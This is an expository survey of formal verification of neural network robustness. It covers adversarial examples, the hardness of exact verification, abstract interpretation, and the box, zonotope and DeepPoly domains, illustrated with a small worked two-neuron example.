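# Abstract interpretation and convex relaxation for verifying neural networks and training them to be provably robust

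## What it means to prove that a classifier is robust

Neural network verification aims to prove mathematical statements about what a trained network does on every input in some set, including inputs nobody has tried. Researchers most often study robustness, the requirement that a small change to an input should not change the network's answer. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) explains that the field settled on this modest property because nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat in a photograph, and so nobody can prove that a network does it correctly. It is easy, however, to write a formula saying that two nearly identical photographs should get the same label.

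Ordinary networks fail this requirement badly. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used numerical optimisation to search for a tiny change to each image that would make an image classifier wrong. They found one for every sample they tried. The changes were hard to see, and they called the resulting images adversarial examples. Random noise does far less harm. On handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while optimised changes roughly a sixteenth of that size left none. Finding no errors among random inputs near an image is therefore only weak evidence that the classifier is robust there.

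In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an arithmetic explanation of adversarial examples. A neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If every input with a positive weight rises by ε and every input with a negative weight falls by ε, the sum grows by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average magnitude of the weights. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Changing each by 2/255 of its range, which few viewers would notice, can move the sum by about 24m.

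### Networks, scores and margins

A feedforward network passes a list of numbers through a fixed sequence of layers that alternate between affine and ReLU. An affine layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W and adds a bias vector b, giving z = Wx + b. A ReLU ("rectified linear unit") layer then replaces each negative number in z with zero and leaves the others unchanged, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU is active where its input is positive and inactive where its input is negative. The last layer is affine and returns a score for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

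Write f(x)ₖ for the score of class k on input x, and let y be the correct class. The margin over a rival class j is

mⱼ(x) = f(x)ᵧ − f(x)ⱼ

and the network classifies x correctly when all its margins are positive.

A robustness proof must also specify which inputs it covers. The usual choice is the ℓ∞ ball (read "L-infinity") around a given input x⁰, which contains all inputs x with |xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ| ≤ ε in every coordinate i. The number ε is called the perturbation radius, and the ball is a box with sides of length 2ε. Goodfellow and colleagues justified small radii by noting that 8-bit images discard differences below 1/255 of the pixel range, so such differences should not affect a classifier's output. The box also has a technical advantage over the round ball of Euclidean distance, because two linear inequalities per coordinate describe it exactly.

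A network is locally robust at x⁰ with radius ε if every input in the ball receives the same, correct class. In terms of margins:

the minimum of mⱼ(x), over all x in the ball and all rivals j ≠ y, is greater than 0.

The property is called "local" because it concerns the inputs around one particular input. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, contrast it with global properties, which do not refer to any particular test input. Global properties would give stronger guarantees, but they are hard even to formulate for images, because a single pixel has no meaning of its own.

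### A network small enough to check by hand

Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. This is the ball of radius 1 around (0, 0). The network has one hidden layer with two neurons:

- z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₁ = ReLU(z₁)
- z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and a₂ = ReLU(z₂)

The correct class has the constant score 2.5 and its only rival has the score a₁ + a₂, so the margin is 2.5 − a₁ − a₂. At the centre of the ball it is 2.5. To find its minimum one needs the largest value of a₁ + a₂, and four cases cover everything the two ReLUs can do:

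- If z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0, then a₁ + a₂ = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁. Here x₁ runs from 0 to 1, so the sum takes every value from 0 to 2.
- If z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ < 0, then a₁ + a₂ = x₁ + x₂. This is at least 0, and it stays below 2, since x₁ < x₂ ≤ 1.
- If z₁ < 0 and z₂ ≥ 0, then a₁ + a₂ = x₁ − x₂, which by symmetry also lies between 0 and 2.
- If both are negative, the sum is 0.

So a₁ + a₂ ranges exactly over [0, 2], the smallest margin is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, and the network is robust. The margin is smallest along the whole edge x₁ = 1, where a₁ = 1 + x₂ and a₂ = 1 − x₂. Each neuron can reach 2, but only at a corner where the other is 0. Several widely used verification methods do not capture this trade-off and so fail to prove the network robust, which makes it a useful test of what each method can express.

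Each of the four cases is a linear programme, which means maximising or minimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Computers can solve linear programmes in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The points that satisfy a set of linear inequalities form a convex set, which contains the line segment between any two of its points. The pairs (z, a) that satisfy a = ReLU(z) do not form a convex set, which is why the calculation had to split into cases. For example, (−2, 0) and (2, 2) both satisfy the equation, but their midpoint (0, 1) does not, because ReLU(0) = 0.

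### Attacks bound the margin from above, proofs from below

An attack is a search for an input in the ball with a negative margin. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues computes how the network's loss (its training error) changes with each input coordinate, then moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that increases the loss. It takes a single step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method is meant to be fast, not to find the smallest harmful change. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack today, takes many smaller steps and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it.

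The margin at the input where an attack ends is an upper bound on the minimum margin. In the example, an attack that stops at (0.5, 0) finds a margin of 1.5, and one that reaches the corner (1, 1) finds 0.5. The second value is the true minimum, but the attack doesn't prove that no other input has a lower margin. Attacks have the same limitation when used to test networks trained to resist them. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on adversarial examples and reduced its error under their one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, but a stronger attack may cause a higher error.

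A proof needs a lower bound on the margin, a number L that the margin never falls below anywhere in the ball. If L is positive, the network is robust. If L is negative, either the network has an adversarial example or the bound is too loose, and L alone doesn't show which. The network in the example is robust, and a method that returns L = 0.1 proves it, but a method that returns L = −1 does not. The closer L is to the true minimum, the tighter the bound.

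A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "not proved" is sound. A method that computes a lower bound on the margin is sound but generally incomplete, while one that computes the exact minimum is both sound and complete. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, describe attack and verification as approaching the same quantity from two sides, and they point out that an attack that found an adversarial example whenever one exists would be a complete verifier.

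### Exact verification is NP-complete

The case split in the example works for any ReLU network. If we fix each ReLU as active or inactive, the whole network becomes affine, and finding the smallest margin is again a linear programme. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ such activation patterns. Complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no method avoids this kind of growth on all networks.

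Deciding whether a counterexample exists is in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. In *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2024) uses as the certificate the activation pattern at the offending input and the output condition that fails there. A linear programme then confirms that such an input exists. This argument requires the ball to have flat sides, so it fails for Euclidean distance, and it requires the weights to be constants. If the weights may vary too, the constraints contain products of unknowns. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that verification then moves to a class that researchers believe to be harder than NP, even for networks with no ReLUs.

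The search is also NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows this with a short construction based on Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Each node i gets an input xᵢ in [0, 1], and each edge between i and j gets two ReLUs, ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) and ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ), which add up to |xᵢ − xⱼ|. The function g is the sum of these values over all edges.

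When every input is 0 or 1, g counts the edges between the zeros and the ones. Intermediate values cannot raise the maximum, because if all inputs but one are fixed, g is a sum of V-shaped functions of that one, and such a sum is largest at an end of the interval. The maximum of g over the box is therefore the size of the largest cut. A classifier with margin k − ½ − g is robust on the box exactly when no cut has k or more edges, so a program that decided robustness exactly would also solve Max-Cut.

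The field usually cites an older result from Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), who argued for NP-completeness in *Reluplex* by encoding logical formulas as networks. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found two gaps in the argument. It used the offending input as the certificate without guaranteeing that the input could be written in few enough digits. It also relied on a small sub-network to force each input close to 0 or 1, but that sub-network allowed every value in between. Sälzer and Lange repaired both steps and showed that one hidden layer is enough for hardness.

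Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Deciding whether a network is robust is the complementary problem, which Wurm classifies as co-NP-complete. The difference matters in practice because a counterexample is short and easy to check, but there is no known way to give every true robustness claim a short proof.

Unless P = NP, then, a sound verifier that always finishes in polynomial time must leave some robust networks unproved. The obvious ways around this are mostly closed as well:

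- **Approximation.** Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum output within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard.
- **Few inputs.** With d inputs, ℓ layers and n neurons per layer, one can enumerate all the linear pieces of the network in roughly n^((ℓ−1)d) steps. Froese and colleagues show that this is essentially the best possible, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how long logical satisfiability problems take.
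- **Noise.** One might hope that hard networks depend on delicate coincidences among their weights. Soltanalian adds a little random noise to every weight and proves, under another standard assumption, that no exact verifier becomes fast on average for every starting network.

These are all worst-case results about networks constructed to be hard, and Soltanalian states that the theorem does not make typical trained networks hard. There is decent evidence that many are not. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs and so up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) activation patterns. They still proved several properties, because the search could ignore many of the ReLUs. A ReLU adds to the difficulty only if it is unstable, meaning that its input can take either sign within the region. Otherwise it needs no case split.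 Both ReLUs in the small example are unstable. Verifiers have improved considerably since then, but *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) still describes challenging properties as often infeasible to verify within a reasonable computing budget.

Some practical verifiers are incomplete and compute only a quick lower bound. Others are complete and use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases only where the quick bound fails, but their running time may become very long.

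### Standard and certified accuracy

Local robustness concerns one input, so researchers evaluate a whole network by repeating the check over a test set of labelled examples. Standard accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness within the chosen radius. Certified accuracy requires correctness because, as Singh and colleagues observe, a network that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust. With ten equally common classes, that network's certified accuracy is 10%.

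Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly. Of those 800, an attack finds adversarial examples for 250, and a verifier proves 480 robust. Standard accuracy is 80% and certified accuracy is 48%. The true share of robustly classified images lies between 48% and 55%, because 70 images remain undecided. A better verifier could raise the 48% without any change to the network, so certified accuracies are comparable only when the verifiers are of similar strength. Kaulen and colleagues therefore measure certified accuracy with a complete verifier, and inputs on which it runs out of time count as not certified.

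Most experiments use the same few image collections. MNIST contains small grey images of handwritten digits, usually with radii of 0.1 or 0.3 of the pixel range. Such large changes are acceptable because, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, each pixel records little more than whether there is ink, and people can still read the digits. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and its standard radii are 2/255 and 8/255. At 8/255, the box is four times as wide as at 2/255 in each of 3,072 coordinates, so many more ReLU inputs can change sign inside it. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels, with a radius of 1/255.

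## How abstract interpretation tracks a whole set of inputs

Abstract interpretation is a theory of how to compute facts that hold on every run of a program without running it on every input. It goes back to *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977), which showed that several apparently unrelated program analyses all replace the program's values with coarser descriptions and compute with those. For example, an analysis might track only the sign of each number. The signs of two factors determine the sign of their product, but the sum of a positive and a negative number can have any sign, so a correct analysis has to return "unknown" for the sum.

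The avionics industry uses Astrée, an analyser built on abstract interpretation, to check C programs of a few million lines for run-time errors, with very few false alarms (Urban and Miné, 2021, *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*). A feedforward network is also a program, and in some ways an easy one to analyse, since it has no loops and only two kinds of instruction. It is difficult to analyse because thousands of numbers change together at every step.

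### Soundness, one layer at a time

For a network f and a set of inputs S, f(S) denotes the set of outputs f(x) for all x in S. If X is the ball around an image, then f(X) contains every output the network can return for inputs in that ball, and local robustness is a property of f(X). This set usually has infinitely many points and a complicated shape, so no program can list it.

Abstract interpretation works with an abstract domain, a family of sets simple enough to store and compute with. An abstract element is the stored description of one such set, such as a list of lower and upper bounds. The concretisation function γ maps each abstract element to the set of points it describes. If a is the pair of intervals [0, 1] and [2, 3], then γ(a) is a rectangle in the plane.

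Each layer f also needs an abstract transformer f♯, a rule that takes one abstract element to another. The transformer is sound if

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f♯(a)) for every abstract element a.

In words, the new element describes every point that the layer can produce from the old one. It may describe other points too.

Soundness of the whole analysis follows from soundness of the parts. Suppose that f♯ is sound for a layer f and g♯ is sound for the next layer g. Then

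g(f(γ(a))) ⊆ g(γ(f♯(a))) ⊆ γ(g♯(f♯(a))).

The first inclusion holds because applying g to a larger set cannot remove any outputs. The second holds because g♯ is sound for every abstract element, including f♯(a). The same argument extends to any number of layers, so a verifier's designer only needs to prove each transformer sound separately.

To verify an input, the program picks an element that contains the ball, passes it through all the transformers, and checks whether every point in the last element has positive margins. If so, the network is robust on the ball. If not, the result is inconclusive, because the points that fail the check may be ones that the analysis added.

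### The box domain

The simplest useful domain consists of boxes, with one interval per neuron. Suppose that the inputs to an affine layer z = Wx + b lie in a box with centre c and radius r, so that each coordinate xⱼ ranges from cⱼ − rⱼ to cⱼ + rⱼ. The smallest box around the outputs has centre c′ and radius r′, where

c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W|r,

and |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. To see why, write xⱼ = cⱼ + rⱼtⱼ with tⱼ between −1 and 1. The output zᵢ is then c′ᵢ plus the sum of the terms Wᵢⱼrⱼtⱼ. That sum is largest when every tⱼ has the same sign as Wᵢⱼ, and its value is then the sum of the terms |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ.

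For a ReLU, the rule is to apply the function to both ends of the interval:

[l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

This works because ReLU never decreases, and Albarghouthi uses the same rule for every other increasing activation function. A box analysis therefore needs about two matrix multiplications per layer, compared with one for an ordinary run of the network, and no domain in common use needs less computation.

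In the first layer, r′ equals εmn, the quantity Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain adversarial examples, and some input in the ball moves the neuron that far. The bound becomes loose in the second layer, where the box rule assumes that all the first-layer neurons can reach their worst values at the same time.

In the small example from the previous section, the inputs x₁ and x₂ form a box with centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1).

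- The affine layer gives z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. The rule puts both in [−2, 2].
- The ReLUs put a₁ and a₂ in [0, 2].
- The sum a₁ + a₂ then lies in [0, 4].

The lower bound on the margin is 2.5 − 4 = −1.5. The true minimum is 0.5, so the network is robust but the analysis fails to prove it.

The error comes entirely from the first step, because the later steps are exact for the box they are given. Since z₁ and z₂ depend on the same two inputs, they satisfy |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, and the reachable pairs fill a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). The box around that diamond has twice its area and includes unreachable points such as (2, 2), which would require x₁ = 2, outside the ball.

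Albarghouthi gives an even smaller example, a network that computes x + (−x). The output is always 0, but for x in [0, 1] the box analysis adds [0, 1] to [−1, 0] and returns [−1, 1]. Boxes are a non-relational domain, so they cannot express connections between neurons' values.

### Best abstractions, and doing without them

It would be convenient if every set had a single most precise description in the domain. With boxes it does: take the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. Write α(S) for that smallest box around S, and write a ⊑ b when the box a lies inside the box b. Then

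α(S) ⊑ a exactly when S ⊆ γ(a).

A pair of functions α and γ with this property is called a Galois connection. Setting a = α(S) shows that α(S) contains S. Any other element a that contains S must satisfy α(S) ⊑ a, so α(S) is the best abstraction of S, meaning the most precise element of the domain that contains it.

A Galois connection also yields a best transformer for every function f, α(f(γ(a))), which applies f exactly to all the points a represents and describes the result as tightly as the domain allows. The three steps in the example were all best transformers for boxes. Together they returned [0, 4], while the best transformer for the whole network returns [0, 2]. Composing best transformers does not always give the best result, because the analysis rounds up to a box after every layer and the next layer must process the added points. Computing the best transformer for the whole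 network would avoid this loss, but it would also give the exact minimum margin, which is NP-hard to find.

In richer domains, some sets may have no best abstraction. According to Cousot (2003), every set has one if and only if the domain contains every intersection of its members, including intersections of infinitely many. Boxes meet this condition if the domain also includes an empty element. Polyhedra, the sets described by finitely many linear inequalities, do not. Archimedes enclosed a disc in polygons with more and more sides, each inside the last. If the sequence continues forever, the intersection of the polygons is the disc, which is not a polygon, so for any polygon around the disc there is a tighter one.

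Zonotopes fail on something much simpler than a disc. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of error terms that each range over an interval, and the coordinates may share these terms. In the plane, every parallelogram is a zonotope, and every zonotope looks the same after a half-turn about its centre. In the small example, the pairs (a₁, a₂) that the network can really produce fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Two parallelograms contain it:

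- the square with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 2);
- the slanted one with corners (0, 0), (0, 2), (2, 0) and (2, −2).

These two zonotopes overlap in exactly the triangle. A best zonotope would have to contain the triangle and fit inside both, so it would have to be the triangle itself. No best zonotope exists, because every zonotope is unchanged by a half-turn about its center and a triangle is not.

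For ReLU networks, the lack of a smallest enclosing shape matters more with zonotopes than with polyhedra. A ReLU network maps a box to a finite union of flat-sided pieces, which has a smallest enclosing polyhedron. A disc, which has none, could appear only if the inputs formed a round ball.

Soundness still holds because the composition proof uses only γ, not α. Cousot notes that the theory can rest on a concretisation function alone when no best abstraction exists. *Abstract Interpretation Frameworks* (Cousot and Cousot, 1992) covers this case. The designer then has to make an arbitrary choice, and Cousot warns that in some circumstances it will not be the best available. With zonotopes, this choice arises at every unstable ReLU. Albarghouthi calls designing rules for making it an art and says it is hard to predict which rules will do well in practice.

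### Loops, and networks that contain one

Much of Cousot and Cousot's theory deals with loops. Feedforward networks have none, so the analysis visits each layer only once. In a program with a loop, the number of iterations may depend on the input, so the analysis has to find a set that another iteration does not enlarge.

Some networks contain a loop. A deep equilibrium model, for example, applies the same layer repeatedly until its internal state s stops changing, then computes its output from that final state. A toy version has one input x between 1 and 1.2, and a state that starts at 0 and follows the update s ← ReLU(s/2 + x). For each x the state converges to 2x, so the final states fill the interval [2, 2.4].

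Kleene iteration, the standard treatment of loops, joins the new set to the old one after every pass. (The join of two intervals is the smallest interval that contains both.) Here it produces [0, 0], [0, 1.2], [0, 1.8], [0, 2.1] and so on, with an upper end that approaches 2.4 but never reaches it. Program analysers end such sequences by widening, which replaces the set with a deliberately larger one, for instance by changing a growing upper bound to infinity. Even without widening, the result would be loose, because it contains the starting value 0 and every state in between. Program analysis has to include those states because a program might crash on any pass, but for an equilibrium network only the final state matters.

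Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, drop the joins. They apply the abstract update repeatedly and stop as soon as the new set lies inside the previous one. In the toy network, the set [0, 4] goes to [1, 3.2], which is inside it. By soundness, a real update that starts in [0, 4] ends in [1, 3.2], so a real sequence that starts in [0, 4] stays in [1, 3.2] from the first update on. Since that sequence converges to the only fixed point, the fixed point must also be in [1, 3.2]. Further abstract updates keep the fixed point inside the set, and here they tighten the bounds to [1.5, 2.8] and then [1.75, 2.6].

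The argument relies on the iteration converging to a unique fixed point, so Müller and colleagues study monotone operator equilibrium models, whose weights have a form that ensures one exists. They also need a quick test of whether one set lies inside another. The exact test is co-NP-complete for zonotopes, so they designed a restricted kind of zonotope, with an added box, for which a sufficient test takes time cubic in the number of state variables.

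The verifier Craft proved 36 of the first 100 MNIST test images robust for a network with 40 state variables and a radius of 0.05, taking about 17 seconds per image. The best earlier method, which used semidefinite programming (a computationally demanding form of convex optimisation), proved 18 in about 196 seconds each. An attack failed on 70 of the images, so up to 34 more may be robust but unproved. For a convolutional model on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, Craft proved 29 of the 32 images on which the attack failed.

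On a network with 87 state variables, the box version found an enclosing set for all 100 images but proved none of them robust, while the full domain proved 30 robust. Loops are hard for boxes, which cannot relate one variable to another, because each pass feeds its overestimates into the next.

### AI2

In 2018, *AI2*, by Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, first applied abstract interpretation to neural networks of realistic size. Its analyser was the first to certify convolutional networks, which slide small grids of shared weights across an image. Its results have since been surpassed, but its design still shows how much of an analyser comes directly from the general theory.

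Gehr and colleagues rewrite a network as a chain of conditional affine transformations. Such a function is either an affine map, a list of cases, each with its own conditions and function, or a composition of these. The conditions may only compare two coordinates or one coordinate with zero. A layer of n ReLUs becomes n two-case functions applied in sequence. The i-th function leaves the vector unchanged if xᵢ ≥ 0 and sets xᵢ to zero if xᵢ < 0. A convolution is an affine map with a repetitive matrix. Max pooling, which keeps the largest number in each small block of an image, has one case for each number that could be the largest.

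A domain needs only three sound operations to handle these layers. It must apply an affine map, restrict an element to the points that satisfy a condition (the meet), and return an element containing two given ones (the join). At a ReLU, the analyser meets the element separately with xᵢ ≥ 0 and xᵢ < 0, sets xᵢ to zero in the second part, and joins the two. For the interval [−2, 2], the meets give [0, 2] and [−2, 0], the second part becomes [0, 0], and the join gives [0, 2], which agrees with the box rule above. Any domain with these operations works with the same code, and AI2 took boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra from a software library.

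With zonotopes, both the meet and the join lose precision, since a zonotope cut by a plane is not generally a zonotope. (Later analysers replaced the split with a single rule for each ReLU.) AI2 could reduce the loss at the join by keeping up to N zonotopes separate and merging two with close centres only when there were more than N. Keeping all four sign cases separate would not help boxes in the small example, because the case where z₁ and z₂ are both non-negative would be the square where each ranges from 0 to 2, which still contains (2, 2).

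The evaluation covered 20 networks with up to 53,000 neurons. Most of it replaced the ℓ∞ ball with a brightening property, in which every pixel with brightness at least 1 − δ may independently rise to any value up to 1. Gehr and colleagues chose 10 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and six values of δ from 0.001 to 0.085, which made 60 properties per network. Because darker pixels stay fixed, these properties are easier to verify than the usual ones about the ball, so the percentages are not comparable with certified accuracies. The sample of 10 images per dataset is also very small.

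Gehr and colleagues compared AI2 with Reluplex, the complete verifier of Katz and colleagues. Reluplex is an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. Both systems had an hour per property on fully connected MNIST networks. On networks of up to about 600 neurons, they proved roughly the same properties. On a network with six layers of 200 neurons, AI2 with sets of up to 64 zonotopes proved 57 of the 60 properties and Reluplex proved 3. With nine such layers, AI2 proved 45 and Reluplex proved none. Without the time limit, Reluplex often ran for more than 24 hours on properties that AI2 had already proved.

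However, Reluplex also disproved some properties of the largest network and returned counterexamples, which AI2 cannot do. Complete verifiers also soon improved. Urban and Miné report that Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, proved or refuted every property in the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark within an hour each, whereas Reluplex had needed more than two days. The comparison still shows that an incomplete analysis could settle most of these questions in minutes.

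Gehr and colleagues used AI2 to compare ways of training networks to resist attacks. For each of 20 MNIST images, they searched for the longest line segment from the image, in the direction of the fast gradient sign attack, on which AI2 could prove that the class stayed the same. The average length was 0.026 for an ordinary network, 0.031 and 0.042 for two networks trained against one-step attacks, and 0.209 for a network trained against projected gradient descent. This was an early sign that training affects how much a verifier can prove, although a line segment is a tiny part of the ball of inputs around an image, and a longer segment may mean either that the network is more robust or that it is easier to analyse.

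The choice of domain strongly affected how many properties the analysis proved. On the MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, boxes proved 11 of the 60 properties and single zonotopes proved 43. On its CIFAR-10 counterpart, boxes proved 25 and zonotopes 35. On the convolutional MNIST network, boxes proved nothing once δ reached 0.025, while zonotopes proved 80% of the properties at both 0.025 and 0.045. Zonotopes averaged less than ten seconds per property on the fully connected MNIST networks. General polyhedra are more precise than zonotopes, but they took several days on even the smallest networks, and Gehr and colleagues left them out of the results.

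## Zonotopes and linear bounds: domains that relate neurons to each other

Boxes fail on the two-neuron example because they do not record that z₁ and z₂ depend on the same two inputs. General polyhedra would record this, but AI2's experiments showed that they are far too slow for networks. Singh and colleagues explain in their 2025 monograph that the classical domains of program analysis suit networks badly because networks have no loops but a very large number of non-linear steps. Researchers therefore developed faster domains that keep only some relations between neurons. Zonotopes describe all neurons through a shared list of error terms. Linear bounds enclose each neuron between two linear functions of earlier neurons.

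### Affine forms with shared error terms

An affine form describes a neuron as a constant plus multiples of error terms e₁, …, eₖ, each of which can take any value between −1 and 1. A zonotope is a list of affine forms, one per neuron, that all use the same error terms. In the example, the inputs are x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂, so the first layer gives

z₁ = e₁ + e₂ and z₂ = e₁ − e₂.

Together these two forms describe exactly the diamond of pairs that the network can reach.

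In matrix notation, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses, a zonotope is the set of points c + Ge, where c is the centre and G the matrix of coefficients. An affine layer turns c + Ge into

W(c + Ge) + b = (Wc + b) + (WG)e,

which is again a zonotope. The step involves no approximation at all. To read off an interval for neuron i, the analysis adds up the absolute values of row i of G and moves that far from cᵢ in both directions.

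Boxes take absolute values too, but after every layer. After two affine layers with weights W₁ and W₂, a box of initial radius r has radius |W₂||W₁|r, while the zonotope's intervals have radius |W₂W₁|r because contributions with opposite signs cancel before the absolute value is taken. In the extreme case, Albarghouthi's network that computes x + (−x), the two terms cancel completely. With x = 0.5 + 0.5e₁, the zonotope analysis returns 0, where boxes returned [−1, 1].

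### The parallelogram around a ReLU

A stable ReLU is easy to handle because it either leaves the affine form unchanged or sets it to 0. An unstable ReLU bends inside its input interval, so no affine form can represent it exactly.

Suppose that the input z ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u. With one new error term, a zonotope can represent any parallelogram that has vertical sides at z = l and z = u and two other sides of some slope λ. For λ between 0 and 1, the lower side can be the line λz, which touches the ReLU at 0. The upper side must clear the ReLU at both ends of the interval. The ReLU lies above λz by −λl at the left end and by (1 − λ)u at the right end, so the parallelogram's height has to be at least the larger of those two numbers. Raising λ increases the left gap and reduces the right one. The height is therefore smallest where they are equal, which gives

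λ = u/(u − l) and height h = −lu/(u − l).

Slopes below 0 or above 1 need a taller parallelogram, so this parallelogram has the least area, −lu. Its upper side runs through (l, 0) and (u, u), the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Albarghouthi derives the rule from the same picture, and *PaRoT* (2020) extends it to any convex or concave activation function by setting λ to the slope of the line between the two ends of the curve.

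The new affine form is

a = λz + h/2 + (h/2)e′,

where the fresh error term e′ covers the height of the parallelogram. In the example, both ReLUs have l = −2 and u = 2, so λ = ½ and h = 1:

- a₁ = ½(e₁ + e₂) + ½ + ½e₃
- a₂ = ½(e₁ − e₂) + ½ + ½e₄
- a₁ + a₂ = 1 + e₁ + ½e₃ + ½e₄

The term e₂ cancels, and the sum lies in [−1, 3]. The true range is [0, 2], and boxes gave [0, 4]. The zonotope gives a tighter upper bound than boxes because it captures part of the trade-off between the two neurons. Its lower bound is looser, since the parallelogram includes negative outputs that no ReLU can produce, such as a = −1 at z = −2. Neither domain is always tighter than the other. A verifier can run both and intersect the results, which gives [0, 3] here, but the lower bound on the margin is then 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, so the network remains unverified.

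*Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepZ, a verifier that uses specialised zonotope rules of this kind for ReLU, tanh and sigmoid. The ReLU rule replaces the split and join that AI2 performed at every unstable ReLU.

Choosing the parallelogram of least area is a rule of thumb, and a different slope at some neuron may give the verifier a better bound on the margin.

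### One line below and one line above

A parallelogram's two sloping sides must be parallel, which restricts how it can approximate a ReLU. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) removed this restriction with a domain called DeepPoly. For each neuron, DeepPoly stores an interval [l, u] and two linear bounds, one lower and one upper, in terms of earlier neurons.

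For an affine neuron, both linear bounds are simply the neuron's own formula. For an unstable ReLU, the upper bound is the same line as in DeepZ:

a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The lower bound can be a ≥ λz for any λ between 0 and 1. This is sound because λz is at most 0 when z is negative and at most z when z is positive. DeepPoly uses either λ = 0 or λ = 1, whichever leaves the smaller triangle between the lower and upper lines. The triangle's area is ½u(u − l) for λ = 0 and ½(−l)(u − l) for λ = 1, so DeepPoly uses λ = 0 when u ≤ −l and λ = 1 otherwise.

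The chosen triangle is never larger than DeepZ's parallelogram. Its area is min(u, −l) times the average of u and −l, while the parallelogram's area is min(u, −l) times the larger of the two. For example, if u = 1 and l = −9, the triangle has area 5 and the parallelogram has area 9.

Other activation functions, such as sigmoid and tanh, need different lines. Both are steepest at 0 and flatten out on either side, so on an interval that contains 0, their slope is smallest at one of the ends. DeepPoly's lower bound is the line that starts on the curve at the left end and has this smallest slope. The curve rises at least as fast as the line throughout the interval, so the line never goes above it.

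### Back-substitution

DeepPoly computes its intervals by back-substitution. To find an upper bound on a neuron, it starts with the neuron's formula and replaces each earlier neuron with that neuron's upper linear bound if its coefficient is positive, or its lower linear bound if its coefficient is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain, then substitutes the inputs' extreme values. To find a lower bound, it swaps the roles of the two linear bounds.

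For the sum a₁ + a₂, the upper bound works out as follows:

- Each ReLU has the upper line ½z + 1, so a₁ + a₂ ≤ ½z₁ + ½z₂ + 2.
- Replacing z₁ by x₁ + x₂ and z₂ by x₁ − x₂ turns the right-hand side into x₁ + 2.
- Since x₁ is at most 1, the sum is at most 3.

Both ReLUs have u = −l, so the two candidate triangles have equal area and DeepPoly takes λ = 0, which makes the lower bound 0. The result is [0, 3], the same as the intersection of boxes and zonotopes. The lower bound on the margin is −0.5, so DeepPoly doesn't prove this network robust either.

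Without this substitution, the analysis would insert the intervals of a₁ and a₂ straight away and get [0, 4], the same result as boxes. A user who needs more speed can stop the substitution at an intermediate layer and use the intervals there, but this loses precision.

The same technique tightens bounds at the output. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a larger network that has the same first layer, where the correct class's score lies in [1, 5.5] and the other class's score lies in [0, 2]. Subtracting these intervals gives a lower bound of −1 on the margin, which is too low to prove that the correct class always scores higher. If DeepPoly instead treats the margin as one more neuron and substitutes back from there, a term the two scores share cancels, and the lower bound rises to 1.

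An unstable ReLU satisfies both a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, but the analysis keeps only one of these lower bounds per neuron. If it kept both, a sum of p neurons with positive coefficients would have 2ᵖ possible lower bounds after a single substitution, and the number would keep growing from layer to layer.

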